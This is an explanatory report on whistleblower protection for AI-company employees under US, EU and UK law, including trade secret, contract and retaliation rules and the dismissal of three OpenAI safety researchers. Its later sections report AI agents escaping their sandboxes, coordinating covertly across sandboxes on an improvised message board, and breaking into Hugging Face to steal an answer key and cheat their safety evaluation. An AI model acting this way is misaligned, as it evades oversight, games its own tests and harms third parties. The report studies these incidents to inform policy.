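### The same code, given to four recipients

In the earlier example, an engineer finds that her company's harness rigs a safety test. The company has advertised the resulting 98% score, so she suspects that it has broken consumer protection law. She works in California, her job gives her access to the harness code, and she has signed a confidentiality agreement.

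If she gives the code to the state attorney general in confidence, she should be immune from trade secret claims. A court would probably also refuse to enforce her contract against her, and a company that sued would draw attention to the rigged test. Her position would be worse if she had used a colleague's login, copied thousands of unrelated files or sent the same material to a reporter, because the company could argue that reporting a violation was not her sole purpose. If the company had never published the score and had broken no law, she might have no immunity.

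Giving the code to a lawyer has much the same result, as long as the insider wants advice about reporting the violation. If she mainly wants a better severance payment, she doesn't meet the "solely" condition. *Unum* suggests that she should take only what proves her point and that her lawyer should act on it soon. Even then, the company might recover its files with a conversion claim. She could reduce the risk by first describing the code to the lawyer and asking what, if anything, to copy.

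Giving the code to the journalist would be much riskier. The immunity would not apply, and after *Callington* she could expect to lose at least the early stages of a contract case. The company could also bring a trade secret claim. Prosecutors would have trouble proving that she intended anyone to profit, so a conviction under section 1832 seems unlikely. She would be safer telling the journalist what the code does without handing over the code, although her agreement might forbid that as well. If the company had already exposed the same code by accident, it would struggle to show that the code was still secret.

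Posting the code in a public repository carries all these risks. She would have no immunity, the company could add a copyright claim, and its loss would be greater because every competitor could read the code. Her legal risk also depends heavily on how much she posts. Ten lines that show the rigged instruction may have little value to a rival and a good fair use defence, but the complete harness would be valuable to a rival and lack a good fair use defence.

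If she had the weights instead of the code, publishing them would be even worse, for the reasons of scale and export law already given. The immunity could in principle cover weights she gave to the attorney general in confidence, but she would have to explain why an official who can demand access from the company needed a copy from her.

### People who republish a leak

Strangers often copy leaked files to other websites. They have signed no contract with the company, but they can be liable for misappropriation if they knew, or had reason to know, that the secret reached them through someone's breach of duty. Their main defence is the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press.

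In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), a radio host broadcast an illegally recorded phone call between two teachers' union officials. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected him because he played no part in the recording and the call concerned a public issue. A journalist who receives an unsolicited document about a rigged safety test could make the same argument. But the court expressly declined to decide whether its reasoning covered trade secrets, and two of the six justices in the majority wrote separately to stress that they considered the ruling narrow.

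California's Supreme Court ruled on the publication of code in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003). Andrew Bunner had posted a program that could decrypt DVDs, and the association said it contained a trade secret. The court accepted that code is speech, but held that a judge could order Bunner to remove the program if the association proved its trade secret claim, because the technical details were not themselves a matter of public concern. This precedent is more worrying for someone who republishes an entire model than for a reporter who prints the lines that prove a deception.

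Bunner eventually won when the case returned to a lower court, which lifted the order because so many people had already posted the program that it was probably no longer secret. A leaked model could lose its secrecy within hours. That would help people who shared it later, but the first person to publish it would still be liable for destroying the secret.

*Ford Motor Company v. Lane* (1999) is more favourable to publishers. Robert Lane ran a website about Ford cars and posted internal company documents from anonymous sources, including material on quality problems with the Mustang. A federal judge in Michigan thought Lane had probably broken the state's trade secret law but refused to forbid further publication, because that would have been a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which American courts almost never allow. Lane could still have faced a claim for damages. The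 case also concerned documents that people read, and a court might be more willing to stop someone from distributing weights that can help build a weapon.

### The European Union's exception

The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive gives whistleblowers a broader defence than section 1833(b). Under Article 5, courts must reject a trade secret claim against someone who disclosed a secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity", if they acted to protect the general public interest. The misconduct need not be illegal, and the article does not limit who may receive the secret. The article separately protects freedom of expression, including the media's.

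Each member state has written the exception into its own law, with some differences. Germany's version depends less on the person's motives and more on whether the disclosure is suited to protecting the public interest. An engineer in Berlin who gave a newspaper proof of the rigged test would have a much better defence to a trade secret claim than her colleague in California.

The exception still requires some kind of wrongdoing. A researcher who thinks a carefully run company is building something too dangerous might not qualify for it. She would also have to show that revealing the secret served the public interest, which is easier with a page of code than with weights that anyone could misuse. Because the directive deals only with trade secrets, a company could still bring a copyright claim over the code.

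## Which laws protect people who report AI dangers

Most American employees work "at will", meaning that a company can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. The trade secret immunity limits lawsuits but does not prevent dismissal, so an insider who reports a danger also needs a law against retaliation. Most such laws for private companies protect reports of illegal conduct, so they do not cover reports of dangers that are legal, as the Right to Warn signatories complained. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes documented cases of models that tried to deceive users, evade restrictions or access other computer systems. A company that trains such a model may not have broken any law.

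Sayidali and colleagues use the attack on Hugging Face to illustrate a gap in legal protection. An OpenAI model undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. They write that if an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body, it is unclear whether the law would have protected her. That would depend on where she worked, what her job was and whom she told.

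### Securities law and Rule 21F-17

Congress has usually protected whistleblowers one industry at a time, after a disaster. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed the collapse of the energy company Enron and protects people who report fraud at public companies. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 followed the financial crisis and set up a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that pays whistleblowers a share of large penalties. AI insiders can use these laws if their company has misled investors, for instance by overstating its safeguards, but the laws offer little to someone whose only complaint is that a model is dangerous.

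The SEC's Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can therefore punish a company for the wording of an agreement even if the agreement never silenced anyone. It brought a record number of these cases in fiscal year 2024, according to Sayidali and colleagues, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. The rule also covers private companies. One of them, the energy company Monolith Resources, paid $225,000 in 2023 because its severance agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards.

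Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. It found that sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. This is why a rule like Rule 21F-17 matters, but it protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. An AI company could comply with it and still forbid its staff to tell a health or security agency about a dangerous model.

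### "Substantial and specific danger"

Federal employees have had broader protection for decades. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects them when they report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" even if nobody has broken a law.

Courts have had to decide how serious a danger must be before the law protects someone who reports it. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the United States Park Police, lost her job after she told The Washington Post in 2003 that a shortage of officers was making parks and roads less safe. In 2010 a federal appeals court said judges should consider how likely the harm is, when it might happen and how bad it would be. The board that hears federal employees' cases then decided that the law protected her.

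An employee of an AI company would find the last of these factors easy to satisfy and the other two hard. A tester with logs of a model trying to leave its test environment can point to a particular system and weakness. Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade concerned a far greater harm, but a judge might well not count it as specific.

Some AI employees may already have this protection without knowing it, because several frontier developers sell their models to the government. The defence bill for fiscal year 2013 created section 4712 of title 41 of the U.S. Code, which protects the staff of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients. The law uses the same phrase and covers reports to members of Congress, inspectors general, law enforcement and managers responsible for investigating misconduct. It does not expressly require the danger to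 come from the government contract, although a company would probably argue that it does. Congress apparently regards the phrase as ordinary wording, since S. 874, a bill on contractors' whistleblowers, repeats it (text on the website Bill Sponsor).

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, includes protections specifically for AI insiders. They apply to "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester clearly qualifies, but a pretraining researcher such as Coxon or a product engineer who found an alarming result by chance might not. Contractors and outside evaluators do not qualify.

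Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. "Illusion" is too strong a word for the protection safety testers get, but it is fair for most of their colleagues.

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the law's safety rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk.

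California reverses the order of the two familiar adjectives and adds a much harder condition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
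- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The attack on Hugging Face fits the second and third descriptions, but it is not known to have killed anyone or caused damage on that scale. This part of the law might therefore not have protected an employee who predicted the attack exactly.

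A covered employee can also report violations of SB 53 itself. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, and it forbids materially false statements about those risks. If a company skips a test it promised in its framework, it breaks the law, and the employee can report this without predicting how many people might die.

Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also run an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports. They must update the whistleblower every month on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors, excluding anyone accused in the report.

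SB 53 bars a frontier developer from making or enforcing an agreement that prevents a covered employee from giving a protected warning. As under Rule 21F-17, writing such a clause is itself a violation. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and ask a judge for a temporary order while the case continues. She has to show that her report contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the report. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

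### New York's labour law and the RAISE Act

New York's protection is less specialised but covers many more people. Section 740 of its labour law applies to private employers in every industry and covers former employees and individual contractors. Since 2022 it has protected anyone who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and it sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger.

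The report can go to a supervisor or to a public body, which includes regulators, legislators and the police. The employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes the supervisor already knows and will not fix the problem. An employee whose chief executive has openly accepted a risk could rely on the second exception. An employee who wins in court can get her job back and recover lost pay and lawyers' fees, and the employer may have to pay punitive damages and a civil penalty of up to $10,000.

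New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has safety rules similar to those in California's SB 53 but lacks its whistleblower protections. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it doesn't define which employees are covered, require an anonymous reporting channel or provide a remedy for retaliation. Its duties begin on January 1, 2027. From then on, section 740 of the state's labor law should protect employees who report breaches of those duties, because they would be reporting illegal conduct.

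*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) describes a September alert in which the state's attorney general directed employees of AI companies to a secure portal where they can remain anonymous. The alert covered unsafe practices as well as illegal ones, which matches section 740 of the state's labour law. But section 740 is of little use to the many AI employees who work in California.

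### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal law could stop protection from depending on location. Three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators, led by Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) as S. 1792 on May 15, 2025, and it went to the committee on health, education, labour and pensions. Coons's office argued in its announcement, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements were deterring AI employees from approaching the government. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, was still campaigning for the bill in October 2026.

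The U.S. Senate bill protects two kinds of report. The first is about an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. The e-mails that the two OpenAI employees sent to executives about weak security would fit this description well. The second is about an "AI violation", which means either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to" a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

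The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. They need only a reasonable belief, so they can still be protected if they turn out to be wrong. They can report to a regulator, the attorney general, a law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, their supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The list does not include journalists or the public. The bill also protects only a "lawful act", which would probably exclude breaking into a restricted system to collect evidence.

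An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, through no fault of hers, she can sue the company in federal court before a jury. If she wins, she gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract can waive these rights, and a company cannot force her into arbitration first.

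The bill gives employees several years to sue, but only if they have first filed a complaint with the Labor Department. It borrows the procedure for those complaints from an aviation law, which sets a 90-day deadline. An employee who discovers a year later why she lost her job might therefore be unable to file a complaint or sue.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) analyse the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, written for two organisations that support it. They object most strongly to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which they call unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They argue that an employee would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. A company could then point to any response, however cosmetic, as a defence.

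Gitau and colleagues slightly overstate the burden on whistleblowers, because the bill requires only a reasonable belief that the company's response was inadequate. But that requirement could still leave someone who reports early unprotected. Suppose a tester warns a regulator on the day she sees a model probing its test environment, before managers have had time to react. She has found a danger, but the company has not yet failed to address it. Gitau and colleagues would remove the requirement and protect any report of a substantial and specific danger, which seems right for a confidential report to an authority.

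The bill also leaves out breaches of state law. An employee who told a federal agency that her company was violating SB 53 would have no federal protection unless she also reported a danger. The gap is odd because the states have written most of the AI safety rules a company could break.

Outside evaluators are not covered either. Gitau and colleagues point out that a tester from an independent organisation might see a company report results selectively, but the company neither employs nor pays her. Sayidali and colleagues add that the company can cut off her access. Congress and the courts have closed similar gaps before. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects the employees of a public company's contractors as well as its own. Gitau and colleagues want the AI bill to cover anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

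It is also unclear whether S. 1792 would protect an employee's shares. Staff at private companies often depend on company-organised sales to cash in their shares, and a court might treat the loss of such shares as too speculative to compensate. Sayidali and colleagues propose adding one sentence to the bill that names cancelling equity as retaliation. Even that might not have helped Daniel Kokotajlo, because the bill protects people for giving information to managers or authorities, whereas OpenAI's terms threatened his equity because he refused to sign a contract. A ban on such contracts, like the one in Rule 21F-17, would have helped him more.

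### The defence bill and the House draft

In June 2026, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also praised the amendment for covering contractors as well as employees, although S. 1792 already covers both.

On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) announced the negotiated text of the bill for fiscal year 2027. Negotiators worked from the version the committee approved on June 16 and the version the House passed on July 22. They did not start from a version passed by the full Senate, so an amendment filed for the Senate floor would have needed their agreement to be included.

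Neither the committee's announcement nor the titles of the nine divisions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) mention AI whistleblowers. This does not establish whether the amendment survived, because a short provision could easily sit inside one of the divisions, such as "Other Matters". Even if it did survive, it was not yet law on December 8, when both houses still had to vote on the negotiated text.

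An earlier House proposal for the same bill would have required the Pentagon to create a central programme for reporting and tracking military AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* (2026). It provided for protected disclosures but left other details vague.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan included whistleblower protection in a much larger package, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The discussion draft, dated June 2, places it in section 113, alongside rules on transparency and independent audits. Sayidali and colleagues say that this draft, like the other federal proposals, uses a reasonable-belief standard, protects internal and external reports, and bars forced arbitration. But they consider it a step forward only "to an extent" and call S. 1792 the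 strongest of the three.

The draft's general definitions resemble California's. They limit frontier developers to companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. S. 1792, by contrast, applies to employers of any size. The draft also sets the same threshold for catastrophic risk as SB 53, so a whistleblower rule tied to that threshold would share SB 53's main weakness.

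Section 121 of the draft concerns the "federalization" of state laws on AI model development. If Congress replaced SB 53 in this way, California employees could lose the law's anonymous reporting channel and its ban on contracts that silence them. S. 1792 contains neither. Employees would then depend heavily on the final wording of section 113.

### The European Union

The EU's whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, protects a wider range of people than any of these American laws. It covers employees, the self-employed, shareholders, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report.

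The EU's Whistleblower Directive applies to breaches of EU law in listed fields. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extended it to breaches of that act from August 2, 2026. A breach can be an act that is unlawful or one that defeats the purpose of a rule. The directive also covers breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to.

A person who reports needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. She can go to an authority without telling her employer first. If the company then dismisses her, it has to prove it had other reasons. She is also not liable for revealing trade secrets or infringing copyright if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The directive therefore protects her from copyright claims, which the EU's trade secrets exception does not cover.

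The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can send them questions through the tool without learning who they are. For the first eight months the tool offered confidentiality, but the EU whistleblower directive did not yet protect people for reports about the AI Act as such.

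The directive protects people who go to the press or the public if they meet one of three conditions. The first is that they reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. The second, which lets them go public without waiting, is that they have reasonable grounds to believe the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. The third is that they would face retaliation for going to the authority, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach, for example because it is colluding with the company.

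A model about to escape onto the internet seems to pose a risk of irreversible damage, but the employee must still connect that risk with a breach of EU law. This is difficult before release, because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. However, the Commission thinks developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must manage serious risks throughout a model's life, including development. A company that ignored signs of an escape in a model meant for Europe might therefore be in breach. The argument for a breach would be much weaker if the company planned to use the model only inside its American offices.

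Whistleblowers' legal remedies also depend on where they work. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the EU's AI Office, but she would struggle to use European law to win back her job.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who report dangers, even if no law has been broken. A worker must reasonably believe that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered" and think the report is in the public interest. She can tell her employer or an official body on a government list. She can also tell a journalist under stricter conditions, including that she is not acting for personal gain. Compensation for being dismissed over a protected report has no upper limit, and a contract cannot forbid such a report.

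The word "likely" in British whistleblowing law could leave some employees who report AI dangers unprotected. In *Kraus v Penson* (2003), an employment appeal tribunal read it to mean more probable than not. An employee who sees a 10% chance that a model will escape and hurt people has good reason to be alarmed, but she does not think the harm is likely in that sense. American judges applying the "substantial and specific danger" standard can give more weight to how bad the harm would be.

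### One warning under each law

Suppose an employee believes that an unreleased model could break out of its test environment. She has logs of two attempts, managers have seen the logs and done nothing, and the company has broken no law. She tells an authority in confidence, and the company fires her. In each row of the table, she works where that law applies.

| Law | Would it protect her? | What decides it |
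|---|---|---|
| **Securities law and Rule 21F-17** | No | The company has not misled investors |
| **Federal contractor law** | Possibly | The company must have a federal contract or grant, and may argue that the danger has to come from it |
| **California's SB 53** | Only in an extreme case | Her job must involve critical safety incidents, and she must foresee more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
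| **New York's labour law** | Probably | The logs help to show a specific danger, and her managers already know |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | No | It has no whistleblower protection of its own |
| **S. 1792** | Probably, if enacted | The managers' inaction looks like a failure to respond appropriately |
| **Defence bill amendment** | Probably, if enacted | Its protections are nearly identical to those of S. 1792 |
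| **Great American AI Act draft** | Uncertain, and not law | Section 113 might depend on the draft's high threshold for catastrophic risk |
| **EU directive** | Probably not | She has no actual or likely breach of EU law to report |
| **United Kingdom** | Possibly | She must believe that harm to someone is likely |

An engineer could lose her job in San Francisco for a warning that could win her compensation in New York. If she worked in California, it would help her to read her company's published safety framework before reporting. If the company had broken a promise in it, she could report a violation of law and would no longer need to prove that a catastrophe was foreseeable.

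### The case against broad protection

Companies can reasonably complain that these standards are vague. S. 1792's definition of artificial intelligence includes any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". The bill excludes common products with embedded AI, such as word processors, but would cover a bank's fraud detection software as well as a frontier model. A manager at that bank would have to guess what counts as a substantial danger and what response a court would find appropriate.

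California's numerical thresholds seem more precise but help less than a company might hope, because nobody can calculate whether an escaped model would injure 40 people or 60. Such thresholds mostly shift the uncertainty to the employee, who has to guess before she reports and faces the consequences if a court disagrees.

Employees might also use these laws to protect themselves from ordinary discipline. Someone who expects to lose her job for poor work could report a danger and then call the dismissal retaliation. She would need to show only that the report contributed to the decision, and even a company that won would spend time and money defending itself. Gitau and colleagues would make this easier by presuming retaliation whenever a company acts against someone within 90 days of a report, though the company could rebut the presumption.

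S. 1792 has some defences against abuse. It requires whistleblowers to reasonably believe what they report, and unlike the SEC's programme, it pays no rewards. A company that had documented an employee's poor performance before the report would also have good evidence for its defence. The early history of Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that employers can do well under such laws. Gitau and colleagues report that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under it were dismissed. That figure does not measure how many claims were frivolous, because many failed only because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the public company.

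The most serious objection to S. 1792 is that it would let an employee give sensitive information to any of the 535 members of Congress but sets no rules for how their offices should protect it. A good report of an AI security vulnerability, for example, explains how someone could steal a model. Some legislators are also worried about insiders themselves. In June 2026 Representative Ronny Jackson proposed the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would have the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance to certain AI contractors on reducing insider threats.

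The Supreme Court faced a similar conflict in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, had told a reporter in 2003 that his agency was cancelling marshals on overnight flights during a hijacking alert. The agency reversed the decision after members of Congress protested, but later dismissed MacLean for revealing sensitive security information. The government argued that protecting him would endanger the public by letting individual employees decide what to reveal. The court accepted that the concern was legitimate but ruled 7–2 for MacLean because only a regulation, not a statute, had forbidden his disclosure.

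S. 1792 largely avoids MacLean's situation because it does not cover reports to the press. Gitau and colleagues would add protection for going public when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Such a rule would need to limit the technical detail people could disclose. An employee could tell the public that a model had escaped its test environment twice and that managers had ignored the escapes, but reveal the method of escape only to an authority that can receive it securely.

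## Whether internal channels work, and what happens to people who use them

Under New York law, employees are normally expected to try reporting a concern to a supervisor before going to a public body, and De George thought ethics required something similar. That is good advice only if someone at the company will act on the report without harming the employee's career. AI companies publish little that would help an employee judge this in advance.

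### What five companies promise their staff

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the public row over its agreements with departing staff. In late 2025, the news outlet Transformer described the policy as quite general, with little detail about how the company would protect people who used it. Transformer also reported that Anthropic was about to become the second major AI company to publish one. Neither Meta nor Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, replied when the outlet asked whether they would do the same.

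The table compares commitments that the five companies made in public in 2024 and 2025.

| Company | Where the commitment appears | Who receives a report | Anonymous reports | Protection from retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Whistleblowing policy, 2024 | Channels run through the legal team | Yes, by hotline | Promised, with little detail |
| **Anthropic** | Responsible Scaling Policy (its rules for managing severe risks), 2024 version | The officer in charge of the policy, or board members if the report is about that officer | Yes | Promised for reports that the company has broken the policy |
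| **Google DeepMind** | Google's general code of conduct | Managers, personnel staff or an ethics helpline | Yes | Promised in general terms |
| **Meta** | Meta's general code of conduct | Managers, personnel staff or a complaints line | Yes | Promised in general terms |
| **xAI** | Risk management framework, 2025 | Government agencies, about imminent threats to public safety | Not specified | Mentioned without detail |

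xAI's commitment is the thinnest, since it describes no channel inside the company. Google's and Meta's codes cover every kind of misconduct, from bribery to harassment, and an engineer with a worrying test result might not find anyone at the other end who understood it. SB 53 now sets a minimum for large developers, including anonymous reports and monthly updates to the person who made one.

An employee still cannot see how earlier reports ended. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, wants companies to publish how often staff use their internal channels and how the companies resolve the reports. OpenAI had not committed to this by late 2025. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish yearly totals for the reports the office reviews, but these will not include complaints that stay inside the company.

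The December 2025 *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. Whistleblowing is only a small part of these grades, which also cover matters such as risk assessment and current harms, so the grades are a poor guide to how a company would treat a particular report.

### Whether managers act on what they hear

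Research on other industries is fairly encouraging. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied hotline records from American public companies and found that those whose staff made more internal reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Well-run companies may simply be better at both encouraging reports and avoiding legal trouble, but the finding is hard to reconcile with internal reports being generally useless.

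The known cases at AI companies look worse. According to AIWI's summary of a Washington Post article, which drew on accounts from more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, safety teams had "repeatedly warned management" that the companies' tools could produce sexual images of children, and the safety organisation had only two or three people for most of 2025. CNN (2026) reports that Grok then generated pornographic images of women and children without consent for weeks before the company stopped it. If the former employees are right, managers had the information they needed and did not act on it in time.

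Press coverage cannot provide a success rate, though, since concerns that managers settle quietly seldom reach a reporter.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

A company can also miss a danger that its own staff have already noticed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns against OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure, traces the July attack on Hugging Face to an event about two months earlier, when models that OpenAI was training found a way to exploit their training environment and reach the internet without permission.

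As early as May, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents working on unrelated tasks in separate sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were communicating on an improvised message board. The team did not understand how much this mattered. Heavy activity by the agents later crashed the service they had compromised, and when OpenAI rebuilt it, the message board disappeared as a side effect.

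The agents then used a chain of attacks to get back onto the internet. They took over a machine on an outside infrastructure provider's network and used it to launch the intrusion into Hugging Face, where they carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. In an August letter to OpenAI, state attorneys general (2026) said the purpose was to steal an answer key so that the agent could cheat on its own safety evaluation.

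In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) write that OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach only after Hugging Face had announced it. Over the following weeks, further incidents came to light involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and American government websites. OpenAI had kept at least one of them quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Altman conceded that "we have not been as fast as we would have liked".

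Some of OpenAI's staff already knew that the attack was not an isolated incident. Senator Blumenthal (2026) quoted an employee who had told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while", and he asked OpenAI for a list of them. On August 10 the office of Greg Casar, a congressman from Texas, asked whether "internal or external actors" had warned the company. OpenAI replied three weeks later, and Casar (2026) called the response insufficient, complaining that the company had not released the logs he had requested.

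A better hotline would probably not have helped the team that saw the message board in May, because they did not realise they had a danger to report. They needed colleagues with the time and expertise to find out why the agents were talking to each other. But employees who knew of later incidents could recognise a pattern that legislators and the public could not, and OpenAI decided when to reveal it.

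### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI asked METR to investigate the attack independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. OpenAI gave METR only limited access, so the investigators needed a lot of help from OpenAI's staff. Their technical contact was Tomek Korbak, who also studied why the written reasoning of OpenAI's newest models, the Astra generation, was becoming harder for people to follow.

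Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. He had been a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. At OpenAI, he was trying to broker an agreement among AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had previously led a team at the UK's AISI.

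For a few weeks OpenAI seemed to be opening up to outside evaluators like METR. On September 12 Altman called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea". Later that month Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. According to Koch, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang two days later.

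The Wall Street Journal broke the news on October 1. It reported an allegation that the three researchers had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI's statement was vaguer. *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (CBS News, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the three had mishandled information "outside established company procedures" and broken "the trust essential to our work".

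A week later the researchers published a four-page letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Their stories differ a good deal, and so do the reasons they say OpenAI gave them.

Korbak said that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. In the letter, he and his colleagues said that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along, and that he had made every effort to follow the rules in place at the time.

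Balesni said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". His work on an agreement between companies required him to talk to outsiders. According to the letter, he coordinated that work with board members and top executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang's case involved access to an executive's e-mail, which the executive had given her for recruiting. She said that when she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. The executive's messages kept appearing among her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident and, by her account, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

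OpenAI responded on October 9 with a public statement and an internal memo. It said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also denied abandoning its safety commitments.

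### Agreed facts and open questions

Neither side disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and accused them of mishandling information. They disagree about OpenAI's motive and about whether the researchers broke any rule that existed at the time. According to NPR, the researchers allege that OpenAI's reasons were pretexts and that it punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. Balesni believes the company fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", but OpenAI rejects that claim.

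The two accounts of Korbak's case may conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI could have dismissed him for how he shared information with METR and still honestly believe that it did not punish him for raising a safety concern. That distinction would do little to reassure his colleagues, because sharing information with METR was how he did his safety work.

OpenAI has not disclosed which documents or messages it objected to, who received them or which rules they broke. It has some good reasons not to. Employers seldom publish evidence against people they dismiss, because doing so invites a lawsuit, and the evidence in this case may be confidential. But OpenAI could still publish its rules on talking to evaluators and the dates they took effect. If the rules were clear before Korbak talked to METR, his defence would be much weaker.

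Wang's account should be the easiest to check, because her requests to the IT department and her message to the executive would normally leave dated records. OpenAI could confirm or contradict her without revealing what was in the e-mail.

One rumour is that the researchers were behind a September 1 article in The Information about a secret technique in the Astra model that had raised security concerns. Korbak and colleagues denied this and said the article had damaged their efforts to stop companies from building models that nobody can monitor. Another rumour concerns a board-level memo that someone had shared. They said OpenAI never raised the matter with them, so they had no chance to respond.

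None of the three describes what they did as whistleblowing. Korbak was talking to an evaluator that OpenAI had chosen, which is acceptable under even the narrowest view of disclosure. His dismissal is therefore more unsettling for other staff than if he had sent documents to a newspaper. He would also have had little legal protection, because SB 53 does not cover reports to outside evaluators.

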